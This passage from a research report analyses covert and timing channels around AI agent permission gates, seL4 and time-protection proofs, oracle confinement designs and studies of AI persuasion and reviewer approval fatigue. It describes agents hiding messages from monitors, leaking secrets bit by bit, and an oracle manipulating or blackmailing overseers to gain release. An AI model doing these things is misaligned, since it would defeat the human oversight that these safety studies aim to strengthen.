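Later methods were more systematic. Wray offered a way to construct all the channels in a system that have timing characteristics, and argued that combining it with Kemmerer's matrix could potentially construct every channel. This does not necessarily refute Lampson, because a method can cover every channel that uses the resources it lists and still leave out a resource.

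Gligor shows how each source of information leaves something out:

- **Manuals** say little about how the system works inside, so an analyst who relies on them may have to guess.
- **Formal specifications** describe a design, and in 1993 there was no formal way to show that the information flows in the code matched those in the specification. On SCOMP, a significant amount of code had no formal specification at all.
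- **Source code** can potentially reveal every storage channel except those caused by hardware, but the work is slow. One such method took two programmer-years to apply to Secure Xenix.

SCOMP's specifications left out some of its code, including the performance monitoring, debugging and audit functions. Engineers had considered these irrelevant to the security policy, even though the functions' variables could provide storage channels. An auditor of the firm's system could make the same mistake by treating the gate's log purely as evidence, without asking who can see it.

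Shared hardware also limits how well a program can be confined. Gligor regards some covert channels as fundamental because they appear whenever programs share processors, memory or the connections between them, whatever the operating system's specification. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* likewise attributes many channels to how systems divide resources among security levels, and says that other ways of dividing them would be somewhat less efficient.

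Schroeder de Witt argues that AI agents make a complete search for covert channels even less realistic. Nobody can fully specify what a trained agent will do, and two agents may learn to communicate in ways outsiders can't predict or recognise. He concludes that removing every covert channel becomes "practically unavailable" once agents are capable enough.

The argument is strongest for outputs the agent writes itself. Neither Kemmerer's matrix nor the unwinding proofs depend on predicting what the agent will do. Both can show, for example, that a supplier has no access to a counter the assistant can change, but not that an email the assistant is allowed to send contains no hidden message.

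Schroeder de Witt also warns that a small leak can do serious harm. An ordinary faulty program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a customer's record, but an agent might choose to reveal only whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, which takes a single bit. His argument is theoretical, and he doesn't measure how often agents do this, but it gives the firm a reason not to dismiss a channel just because it is narrow.

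### Side effects of an agent gate's refusal

Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* lists delays, retries and counters among the effects that an agent gate's refusal can have. Other designs create some of these effects on purpose.

An agent can learn about the policy from a refusal. The gate in *Sapien* (2026) gives the agent the source code of the broken rule and identifies the argument that broke it. This helps an honest agent correct its request, as the feedback in *LEANGUARD* does, but it also reveals how the gate works.

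A gate gives the program information even when it answers only yes or no. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes a system that keeps protected data away from the program running the agent. Its security proof starts by listing what that program may learn, including the gate's decisions, and guarantees that the program learns essentially nothing else. This is a weaker guarantee than saying that the program learns nothing.

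A refusal can also leave a record that other people can see, such as the entry in the gate's log. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, the log also records who or what made the decision.

*AgenticOS* (2026) concedes that its operating system for agents cannot completely eliminate covert channels. The goal is to reduce them to a level that operators can model and monitor.

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) focuses on how a refusal can influence an action that the gate later allows. Chinaei classifies this as a storage channel, with the agent's history as the storage, and presents a gate that records refusals and links each one to the agent's next action. Chinaei does not claim full non-interference, because nobody can track every indirect influence through a model whose reasoning is opaque. The gate can't determine whether a refusal influenced the next action, so it may block a harmless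 action just because it followed a refusal.

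## How much can covert and timing channels carry, and can they be closed?

A gate's refusal conveys some information, like the error messages denying access that Millen (1987) describes. If designers can't remove every such signal, they need to know how fast the remaining ones can carry information and whether slow ones are safe to ignore.

### Measuring a channel

Engineers describe a channel by its *capacity*, the highest rate at which a sender and receiver could use it if they agreed on the best possible code. The unit is bits per second, and one bit answers one yes-or-no question. Gligor's 1993 guide, also called the *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline* and part of the government series *The Rainbow Books*, gives a formula for channels without noise:

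*C = the limit of log₂ N(t) / t as t grows*

Here N(t) is the number of different messages the sender could transmit in t seconds. Suppose each signal is a 0 or a 1 and takes half a second. In 10 seconds the sender can transmit 20 signals, which allows 2²⁰ different messages, so the capacity is 20 bits in 10 seconds, or 2 bits per second.

On a real computer, the time per signal depends on the operations used to send it. Gligor analyzes two channels in Secure Xenix. One uses a table of files that a program can fill up, and carries about 47 bits per second. The other is the directory channel from the previous section, in which a low-level program learns whether a directory is empty by trying to remove it. It carries only about half a bit per second, because trying to remove a directory could take three seconds.

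Noise and delays from other programs on the same computer can cut a channel's rate by up to about 75%. Gligor still tells analysts to ignore this reduction when calculating capacity, because the computer may not always be busy.

Claude Shannon's information theory explains why noise slows a channel without stopping it. If noise flips a fraction *p* of the 0s and 1s at random, each signal can still carry this many bits:

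*1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)*

With 10% of signals wrong, the capacity is 0.53 bits per signal. With 40% wrong, it is 0.03 bits, so a sender with a good code can still get a message through at about 3% of the error-free speed. The capacity reaches zero only at 50%, when the receiver can do no better than guess.

A capacity figure for one channel can also understate the total, because a sender may be able to use several channels at once, and their rates then add up. The official US criteria did not require developers to consider this. Gligor also describes transient channels, which transfer a fixed amount of data and then disappear, so the amount matters more than the rate.

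### The official thresholds

The US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, set out three thresholds in a chapter called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*.

| Capacity | Guidance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | Counts as "high" | Many computer terminals ran at about this speed, and a system that leaks as fast as a common device prints hardly deserves the name "secure" |
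| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most applications | Many slow channels are deeply ingrained in a system's design, and slowing them further could be very expensive |
| Above 0.1 bits per second | Operators should be able to audit its use, where possible | Auditing lets them detect and correct serious leaks without slowing the system |

Gligor summarises the official approach to channels below 0.1 bits per second as a "don't care" policy. He admits that no specific policy justifies the figures of 0.1 and 1 bits per second. They rest on a judgement that controlling channels slows computers down and that most users can tolerate a leak of 1 bit per second.

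The 100-bit threshold is outdated. According to Millen, its inventors were thinking of teletypes, and engineers have since found nearly unavoidable hardware channels that carry thousands of bits per second.

### How long would a key stay secret?

Millen points out that a computer's most valuable information is probably its 512-bit encryption key, and asks how long the key would stay secret if it leaked at one bit per second. Each time in the table is the size of a secret divided by the leak rate.

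| Rate (bits per second) | 512-bit key | 64-bit key | One yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 1 | 8 minutes 32 seconds | 64 seconds | 1 second |
| 0.1 | 85 minutes 20 seconds | 10 minutes 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 0.002 | About 3 days | About 9 hours | 8 minutes 20 seconds |

The Orange Book considers covert channels slower than one bit per second acceptable in most applications, but a channel just under that limit could leak a 512-bit key in about nine minutes. Even a channel just under one bit every ten seconds, too slow to require auditing, could leak the key in about an hour and a half.

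The last row comes from an example in Gligor's guide. A system generates 64-bit keys that each last for an eight-hour session. At 0.1 bits per second, a key would leak in under 11 minutes and be exposed for most of its life, so he suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second. Another system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about 2 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak at most 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the total, and he regards that threat as negligible. The two acceptable rates differ by a factor of five million. Gligor concludes that choosing a suitable limit requires knowing what the system will be used for.

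A customer therefore learns very little from a certificate of "low" leakage. Suppose the firm certifies that its accounts assistant leaks less than 0.1 bits per second. Over 30 days of continuous operation, that allows up to 259,200 bits, or about 32,000 characters of plain text. A limit on the total bits leaked over a stated period would be more useful, because the customer could compare it with the size of the smallest secret the assistant handles.

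Auditing wouldn't necessarily show what had leaked, either. Gligor notes that auditors can sometimes tell from a log that programs used a channel, but they generally can't recover the message, because the sender can encrypt it first. Legitimate programs may also use the same operations all the time, and auditing is impractical for some timing channels.

### Slowing a channel down

The cleanest remedy is to stop programs from sharing the resource. If each security level has its own fixed share of memory, no program can signal to another level by using memory up. This can waste memory, since one share may sit idle while another is full. Some hardware, such as the connections between processors and memory, can't be divided this way, so programs at different levels have to take turns. That may leave processors idle, and Gligor expects a significant slowdown when the waiting programs all belong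 to different levels.

*Fuzzy time* shows programs a clock that drifts randomly from real time, so a receiver can't measure short delays precisely. On a VAX computer, this slowed the system by 5–6%, and Gligor considers it practical even where speed matters. But it adds noise, which lowers the rate of timing channels without necessarily closing them. Lipner's objection about clocks outside the computer also still applies.

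The *NRL Pump*, from the US Naval Research Laboratory, addresses a narrower problem, the timing of acknowledgements. A low-security program may send data to a high-security one, but reliable delivery requires an acknowledgement of each message, and the high-security program can pass information back by varying when it acknowledges. Millen explains that the Pump reduces this channel by adding random delays to the acknowledgements. Some information may still get through because the acknowledgements must eventually arrive, and the delays make the sender wait longer.

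A simpler approach is to slow everything down. Millen describes a system with an adjustable setting that adds a given number of milliseconds to every request a program makes to the operating system. With a long enough delay, the leak can be as slow as the operator likes, but so is the computer. Gligor's guide includes a formula that shows how expensive this gets:

*rate = 1 / (time to set the signal + time to read it + time for two switches between programs)*

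For the file-table channel, the times are about 3, 12 and 6 milliseconds, which gives 47 bits per second. The operator has to add almost a second of delay per bit to bring that down to 1 bit per second, and almost ten seconds to reach 0.1.

Designers can sometimes avoid slowing down honest users by delaying only error messages. A program that signals by filling up a table depends on the resulting errors, which are rare in normal use, so Gligor recommends delaying them. The same reasoning could apply to a gate that seldom refuses anything, but a gate like the strict one in Ray's experiment would delay most of the agent's work.

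Adding the same delay to every answer also leaves the timing differences between answers intact. If a gate takes 10 milliseconds to approve a request and 50 to refuse one, adding 100 milliseconds to both means the answers arrive after 110 and 150. To hide the difference, the gate would have to hold every answer until the slowest possible answer would have been ready.

### A limit on total leakage

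The time of a single event can in principle encode an unlimited amount of information, as Zhang, Askarov and Myers point out in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*. If an email could arrive at any time within five minutes, and the observer can measure its arrival to the millisecond, there are 300,000 possible times, enough to encode about 18 bits. A more precise clock would allow more bits.

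*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a *mitigator*, a program that delays a system's outputs so that their timing contains only a bounded total amount of information. The mitigator treats the system as a black box, so nobody has to work out why its timing varies. Operators can choose any bound, but a tighter one makes the system slower.

A simple schedule shows how such a bound can arise. Suppose the mitigator plans to release one output every second. As long as an output is ready each time, the outputs arrive at regular intervals and the observer learns nothing from the timing. If no output is ready, the observer notices a gap, and the mitigator doubles the interval for the rest of the run.

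1. To cause *k* gaps, the system needs at least 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1 seconds.
2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so there can be at most 16 gaps.
3. Each gap falls at one of 86,400 moments, which takes about 16.4 bits to specify.
4. The timing therefore reveals at most about 16 × 16.4 ≈ 262 bits in a day.

By comparison, a steady leak of 0.1 bits per second would reveal 8,640 bits in a day. The limit under this schedule grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the running time, so the average rate keeps falling. But 262 bits is still enough to leak four of Gligor's 64-bit keys, and after 16 gaps the system would produce only one output every 18 hours.

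The bound covers only the timing of outputs. If the assistant wrote the firm's bank details in an email, a mitigator would control when the email was sent but would not remove the details. Askarov and colleagues show that their mitigators combine well with information-flow control, which restricts what the outputs contain.

### The strongest proof so far

The best evidence that engineers can close a whole class of channels comes from seL4, a *microkernel*, which is a very small operating-system core that leaves most services to ordinary programs. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved in *seL4* that the microkernel can enforce a version of intransitive non-interference, which permits effects only along approved routes. An operator divides the system into *partitions*, each with its own programs and memory, and specifies which partitions may send information to which others.

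The proof applies to the 8,830 lines of C code that make up the kernel. Many earlier proofs covered only a hand-written model of the system, so a programming mistake could have invalidated them. Murray and colleagues also assumed that all the programs outside the kernel may be malicious, work together, and know the kernel's code and the configuration of the whole system. A computer checked every step of the proof. The work took about 51 person-months over 21 months, on top of 25 person-years for an earlier proof that the code meets its specification.

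The proof revealed channels that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears, so what happens when a program gives up its permission depends on whether another partition still has one. Murray and colleagues dealt with this by requiring the operator to store a spare copy of each shared permission where no program can delete it.

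Their result depends on several other conditions:

- The hardware, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code work correctly. The 2013 proof also relied on the compiler, but an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output on supported hardware.
- Devices such as network cards can't write directly to memory.
- The kernel receives interrupts only from its timer, so programs have to keep checking whether a device needs attention.
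- The computer uses a single processor.

Under these conditions, the proof rules out storage channels in the kernel, but not those in hardware that the kernel never reads, such as an extra processor register that was overlooked and isn't cleared between programs. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the verification doesn't model time, so it can't support any claim about timing channels. The developers concede in *What the Proofs Assume*, on seL4's website, that information-flow proofs "can never be absolute", because they cover only the channels that appear in the model of the hardware.

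In 2013, Murray and colleagues thought nobody could fully prevent timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that operators could only reduce the leak as much as the risk required.

If the firm ran its assistant in one partition and its payroll program in another, the proof could support the claim that the assistant can't affect payroll through the kernel's stored data. The gate would run outside the kernel, so its behaviour would need a separate proof.

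### Time protection

Many timing channels come from hardware that makes computers faster. A processor keeps recently used data in a *cache*, a small, fast memory. When one program takes over from another, its speed depends on what the previous program left in the cache. This can expose a secret even if neither program's designer intended it. Security researchers call this a *side channel* when the sender leaks information unwittingly, and in this context they use "covert channel" only when the sender leaks it deliberately.

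Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) argue in *Time Protection* that operating systems should separate programs in time as strictly as they already separate them in memory. Their experimental version of seL4 does this partly by giving each partition its own region of the larger caches and its own copy of the kernel. On every switch between partitions, it also clears the small caches and other short-term records inside the processor, then waits until the longest possible clearing time has passed, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing.

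They measured how much a receiver learned on average from each signal, in thousandths of a bit. Samples vary randomly, so they shuffled the data to find how large a leak could appear by chance. The last column gives the highest result still consistent with no leak.

| Channel | Unprotected | With time protection | Consistent with no leak up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared kernel, Intel | 790 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
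| Level-1 data cache, Intel | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Level-2 cache, Intel | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Level-2 cache, Arm | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The shared-kernel channel carried 395 bits per second without protection and 0.6 thousandths of a bit per signal with it. Ge and colleagues treat anything below one thousandth of a bit per signal as closed or negligible, so they count the protected channel as closed. However, if the sender could still send one signal every 2 milliseconds, the protected channel would carry 0.3 bits per second. That is above the Orange Book's threshold for auditing and would leak a 512-bit key in about 28 minutes.

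The level-2 cache on the Intel processor clearly still leaked. Ge and colleagues suspect the prefetcher, hardware that guesses which data a program will need next, because turning it off reduced the leak to 6.4. Clearing every cache with the prefetcher off closed the channel, but each switch then took 271 microseconds instead of 30. Time protection itself had little effect on speed, since most of the test programs on the Intel machine slowed down by less than 2% with half the cache.

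The guarantee against deliberate leaks assumes that only one partition runs at a time. Two partitions running at once compete for the connection to memory, and Ge and colleagues think it is probably impossible to close that channel on current hardware. For cloud computing, they tried to prevent only side channels. They considered deliberate leaks impossible to prevent there because customers' programs can communicate with the outside world. The firm's assistant is in a similar position because it sends proposals and emails.

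### Is the timing proof finished?

As of September 2026, nobody had finished the proof that seL4 enforces time protection. Predicting timing exactly would require a detailed model of the processor, which manufacturers don't publish and which would be too complicated to reason about. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, avoided the need for such a model by calculating the set of all memory addresses a program might touch, rather than exactly what it does to the cache. If that set always stays within the program's own partition, the exact order of its accesses doesn't matter. They proved that a system that tracks these addresses securely has time protection, provided the system and its hardware meet certain requirements.

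Ordinary processors don't meet the hardware requirements. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the Intel and Arm machines in the earlier tests had no way to clear some of their internal records, and in some cases no way to turn off the feature that kept them. But an open-source processor design called Cheshire now has the hardware support those machines lacked, including an instruction that clears everything inside the processor core and then waits for a fixed time. In an earlier version of the design, this instruction increased the chip's area by 0.4%.

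The remaining work is to connect the new argument to seL4's existing proofs, which contain more than a million lines. According to Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection?* (September 2026), the original approach broke these proofs in more than 685 places, even after the team had repaired others. A change of approach has since removed the main cause, but Sison describes the verification as ongoing. In *Refining seL4’s Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, Liang (2025) worked on one of the missing steps, showing that the kernel's C code stays within the same addresses as a simpler version of the program.

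Even when complete, the first version of the proof will cover only partitions that are forbidden any communication. That restriction is as impractical for an agent as Lampson's total isolation. The team plans to verify one-way communication later.

### What encrypted model traffic reveals

Timing can reveal information about an AI agent before its proposal reaches a gate. Many companies run agents on a language model hosted in someone else's data centre, which sends its replies over the internet in small pieces. Encryption hides the text but not the size of each packet or the time it arrives.

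*Whisper Leak* (2025), a Microsoft study, used these two measurements to work out what people were asking about. Its method learns which sequences of packet sizes and gaps between packets go with a topic, then classifies new conversations without reconstructing the words. Earlier attacks had used the length of each *token* (a word fragment the model produces), the total number of tokens, variations in speed caused by techniques that make models more efficient, or caches shared by several users.

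Some providers send several tokens in one packet, which makes it harder to see the length of each. *Whisper Leak* found its method effective across providers, including those that group tokens. Grouping alone therefore doesn't hide the topic, because the sequence of packet sizes and times still contains a pattern.

Suppose the firm's assistant queries its model about a disputed invoice, and the model proposes a payment that the gate blocks. Someone watching the firm's internet connection might learn that the conversation was about a legal dispute. The gate could not have prevented this, because the packets crossed the network before the proposal reached the gate.

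### Is a small leak good enough?

The Orange Book takes the practical view that a slow leak is acceptable in most applications. This makes sense when the secret is large, as with the satellite images, or soon becomes worthless. Covert channels are also hard to use. According to Millen, an attacker needs a hidden program that finds the sensitive data, encodes it and leaks it over a long period, and a second program that receives it at the same time, all without setting off an alarm. The security expert Bob Morris answered only "yes" when asked at a workshop whether any malicious party had actually tried.

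In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann take the stricter view that many applications should not tolerate any leak between security levels, even a slow one. They also had an idea for a system that would share data from a disk without covert channels. Nobody built it, and Millen suspects that potential sponsors preferred to keep believing it was impossible.

The practical view is reasonable for bulk data, but the stricter one is right about short secrets. To keep a single yes-or-no answer from leaking during an eight-hour day, a channel's capacity would have to be below 0.000035 bits per second, nearly 3,000 times lower than the Orange Book's threshold for auditing. Schroeder de Witt's example, whether a customer is likely to default on a loan, is a secret of this size. So is whether the firm will accept a supplier's price increase, and a supplier who learned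 that in advance would know whether to hold out.

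## Is it an effect when a person reads the proposal?

An agent can reach people without a covert channel if the gate passes its proposals on to them. When a gate escalates an action, a reviewer reads the proposal before deciding. When it refuses outright, the text may still go into a log that someone reads later. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* describes a design that logs the requested operation, its arguments and the agent's reasoning before anyone decides whether to allow the operation, so the log includes refused proposals too.

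Refusals can also bring in a reader who would otherwise not have been involved. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a program reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

Suppose the firm's gate escalates the $500 payment to a reviewer, who reads in the assistant's explanation that the supplier will stop deliveries on Friday. The reviewer refuses the payment because it exceeds the assistant's limit, then logs in to the bank and pays the bill by hand. The refused action did not run, and the bank's records correctly show a payment made by a person, but that person paid because of what the assistant wrote.

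### The proposal and the bill

The bill in Lampson's note raises the same difficulty, because the customer can't simply block it. Lampson proposed either a strict format for the bill or masking, in which the customer writes it.

These remedies work less well for a proposal. A bill may need little more than a total, but a reviewer who sees only "payment, $500" can't judge whether the firm owes the money. Masking would defeat the purpose of the review, which is to find out what the assistant would do.

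The two outputs also have different readers. The bill goes to the service's owner, who may have written the service to leak. The proposal goes to a reviewer who works for the firm and may be entitled to see everything in it, so the firm has less reason to worry about what the reviewer learns than about what the reviewer does next.

### The strict view

Under a strict view, anything that can change a human decision is an effect. This view comes from research on *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous".

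*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explains why confinement is not enough. Even if an oracle has no other way to act, "the AI can affect the world through its answers". It might trick, bribe or blackmail the people in charge into giving it more control, or give answers whose later consequences lead to its release.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would get it released, and that release brings the highest reward. An oracle that maximises its reward will then choose such an answer. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, on the reasoning that a design that is safe under them should also be safe in easier cases. They are not estimates of how persuasive an oracle would be or findings about existing systems.

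If every proposal an agent makes goes to a person and nothing runs automatically, the agent is in much the same position as an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke present two oracle designs that they consider safe and useful, but each gives up some of what a reviewer would want.

### Answers scored only when nobody reads them

The *counterfactual oracle* can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

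1. Someone asks for a value that a program can check later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers, and a random draw determines what happens next.
3. In most cases, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards.
4. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone. A program waits for the true value and scores the oracle on how close it came.

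Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

*R = I × S(F, o)*

Here *I* is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 if it didn't, *F* is the true value, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a scoring rule that gives an honest estimate the highest average score. One such rule is −(F − o)². If a share is equally likely to end at $10 or $20, an answer of 15 scores −25 either way, while an answer of 10 scores either 0 or −100, for an average of −50. So the oracle does best by answering 15. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because the reward is always zero when people read the answer.

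The drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company on course to make 6 would make 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

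A warning's effect on its reader can be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them.

The design also limits which questions people can ask, because a program has to be able to score the answer without anyone reading it. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer is hidden. The firm could ask how much a supplier will invoice next month, but it would struggle to ask whether to pay a disputed bill, because no later figure would show which answer was right. Once an answer has been hidden, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle might anticipate this and describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

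A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to manipulate its readers, but they still read most of its answers and act on them. The design therefore makes the oracle's influence on readers safer but doesn't provide non-interference towards them.

### Answers from a short list

The *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a fixed list of answers that people believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". The reader gets no explanation and no answer that the list's author didn't think of.

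People always read an oracle's answers, so a prediction can make itself come true. If the oracle predicts that a share will rise, investors may buy it and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it.

Unlike the counterfactual design, this one can handle some questions that have no measurable answer. For example, people could ask the oracle which research project to fund, fund both its choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The comparison can be entirely subjective.

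At the firm, the assistant might choose between "pay", "query the invoice" and "wait". It could no longer write an alarming story about Friday's deliveries, but the reviewer would have to look up the reasons for and against paying.

### Why bits do not measure influence

A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information.

| Number of options | Most the choice can carry |
|---|---|
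| 2 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 1.6 bits |
| 32 | 5 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 bits |

Armstrong and O'Rourke use this measure to show how safe answers can combine into an unsafe one. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is harmless, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a harmful message. The same concern applies to a single oracle that maximizes its total reward over many questions, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require that it maximize only the reward for its next answer.

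The firm's three-option list would carry at most about 1,585 bits over 1,000 proposals. That might be an acceptable limit on leaks, but it is a poor measure of the assistant's influence, because the formula depends only on how many different messages a reader could receive, not on what the reader does with them. A choice between "pay" and "don't pay" carries at most one bit whether the invoice is for $5 or $5 million. A long explanation can carry thousands of bits and change nothing if the reviewer skips it.

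A short list is still useful because people can consider every possible message in advance. They can't do that with free text, which may also contain a hidden message that an ordinary reader wouldn't notice.

### The scoped view

A firm that sets up a review wants proposals to influence what its reviewers decide. On the scoped view, review is therefore an authorised channel, and a certificate should cover only unauthorised effects. This fits Gligor's preferred definition of a covert channel, under which communication is covert only if the security policy forbids it. The scoped view makes a deliberate exception, as declassification does. The matching test in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* makes the same exception. It compares approved actions with changes to the monitored data and leaves out what reviewers learned from the requests.

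Reading a proposal can have consequences, as the strict view holds, but a certificate based on that view would be a poor one. An agent that sent a reviewer one accurate request would fail certification just like an agent that deceived the reviewer into emptying the account.

The scoped view has the opposite weakness. If the reviewer approves a payment because of a false explanation, the payment counts as authorised and the records match. If the reviewer pays the $500 by hand, the payment counts as the reviewer's own act. That seems fair if the reviewer checked the invoice and decided that the firm owed the money, but much less fair if the reviewer simply believed the warning about deliveries. The value of a scoped certificate therefore depends on how easily text sways reviewers and how carefully they check it.

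### How far can text move a reader?

Most large experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 for about ten minutes. In some debates, the opponent also received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, it raised by 81.2% the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent, compared with a human opponent who had no details. When GPT-4 didn't have them, the increase was 21.9%, which could easily be chance.

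The original article concluded that personal details made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues withdrew that conclusion in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error, because the difference between GPT-4 with and without the details could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on a 100-point agreement scale. Telling a model to use facts and evidence helped more, shifting agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model simply told to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

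In one condition of the same experiments, people read a 200-word message and could not reply, which resembles reading a written proposal. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% (2.94 points) more persuasive than its written message, which implies that the message alone had an effect of about 7 points.

Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people in Britain to talk to an AI model and then gave them the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Conversations about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, compared with conversations about a neutral topic.

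The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between the two effects was close to zero (0.05). In the second study, a strategy based on information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures. The effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which suggests that the AI mostly prompted them to do something they already favoured.

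People in these experiments were paid to take part in a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested more ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot and secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, those users' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

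Lack of exposure explains part of the difference. Four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics. But the estimated effect on people who received the chatbot's arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention in a conversation about something else is much weaker than a sustained argument. In the stealth group, the passages that mentioned basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

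### How carefully do reviewers check?

The best evidence on this question comes from programmers who use AI agents, because they review many actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and the company later put the figure at 97%. Anthropic calls the underlying problem *approval fatigue*: people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

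A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most requests are probably safe. To find out whether people notice a dangerous one, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command didn't run even if the tester approved it.

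Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's program blocked 89% of the same commands. The table shows how their decisions overlapped.

| | Program blocked | Program allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the firm had required approval from both the program and the testers, the testers would have stopped only 6 commands that the program missed. The testers also became less careful, refusing about 17% of commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

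These numbers probably overstate how careless people are with their own work, since the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Still, the result is too large to dismiss, and other evidence supports it.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show why, but it suggests that knowing about the risk is not enough to make people check.

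Reviewers may also relax with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 400 people's reviews of code written by AI agents, 11,429 in total and at least ten per person. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell.

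Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code had improved. If it had, approving more of it would make sense. The approval rates are also far below Anthropic's 97%, perhaps because judging finished code is a different task from answering a request that interrupts other work.

Claude Code users similarly reject only 3% of requests to take an action but 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Some of the plan rejections may be requests for changes, but they suggest that people read a plan and think about it.

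Sometimes reviewers don't have the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

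### From political opinions to payments

The political experiments apply only partly to people who review an agent's actions. The stealth chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, whereas a gate shows a reviewer every escalated proposal. The reviewer usually reads a short text rather than holding a conversation, so the 7-point effect of a written message is a better guide than the larger effect of a chat. Approving a payment is an action, so the petition results are more relevant than the opinion results. The two sets of results were uncorrelated, so the firm can't use research on opinions to predict which explanations would win the most approvals.

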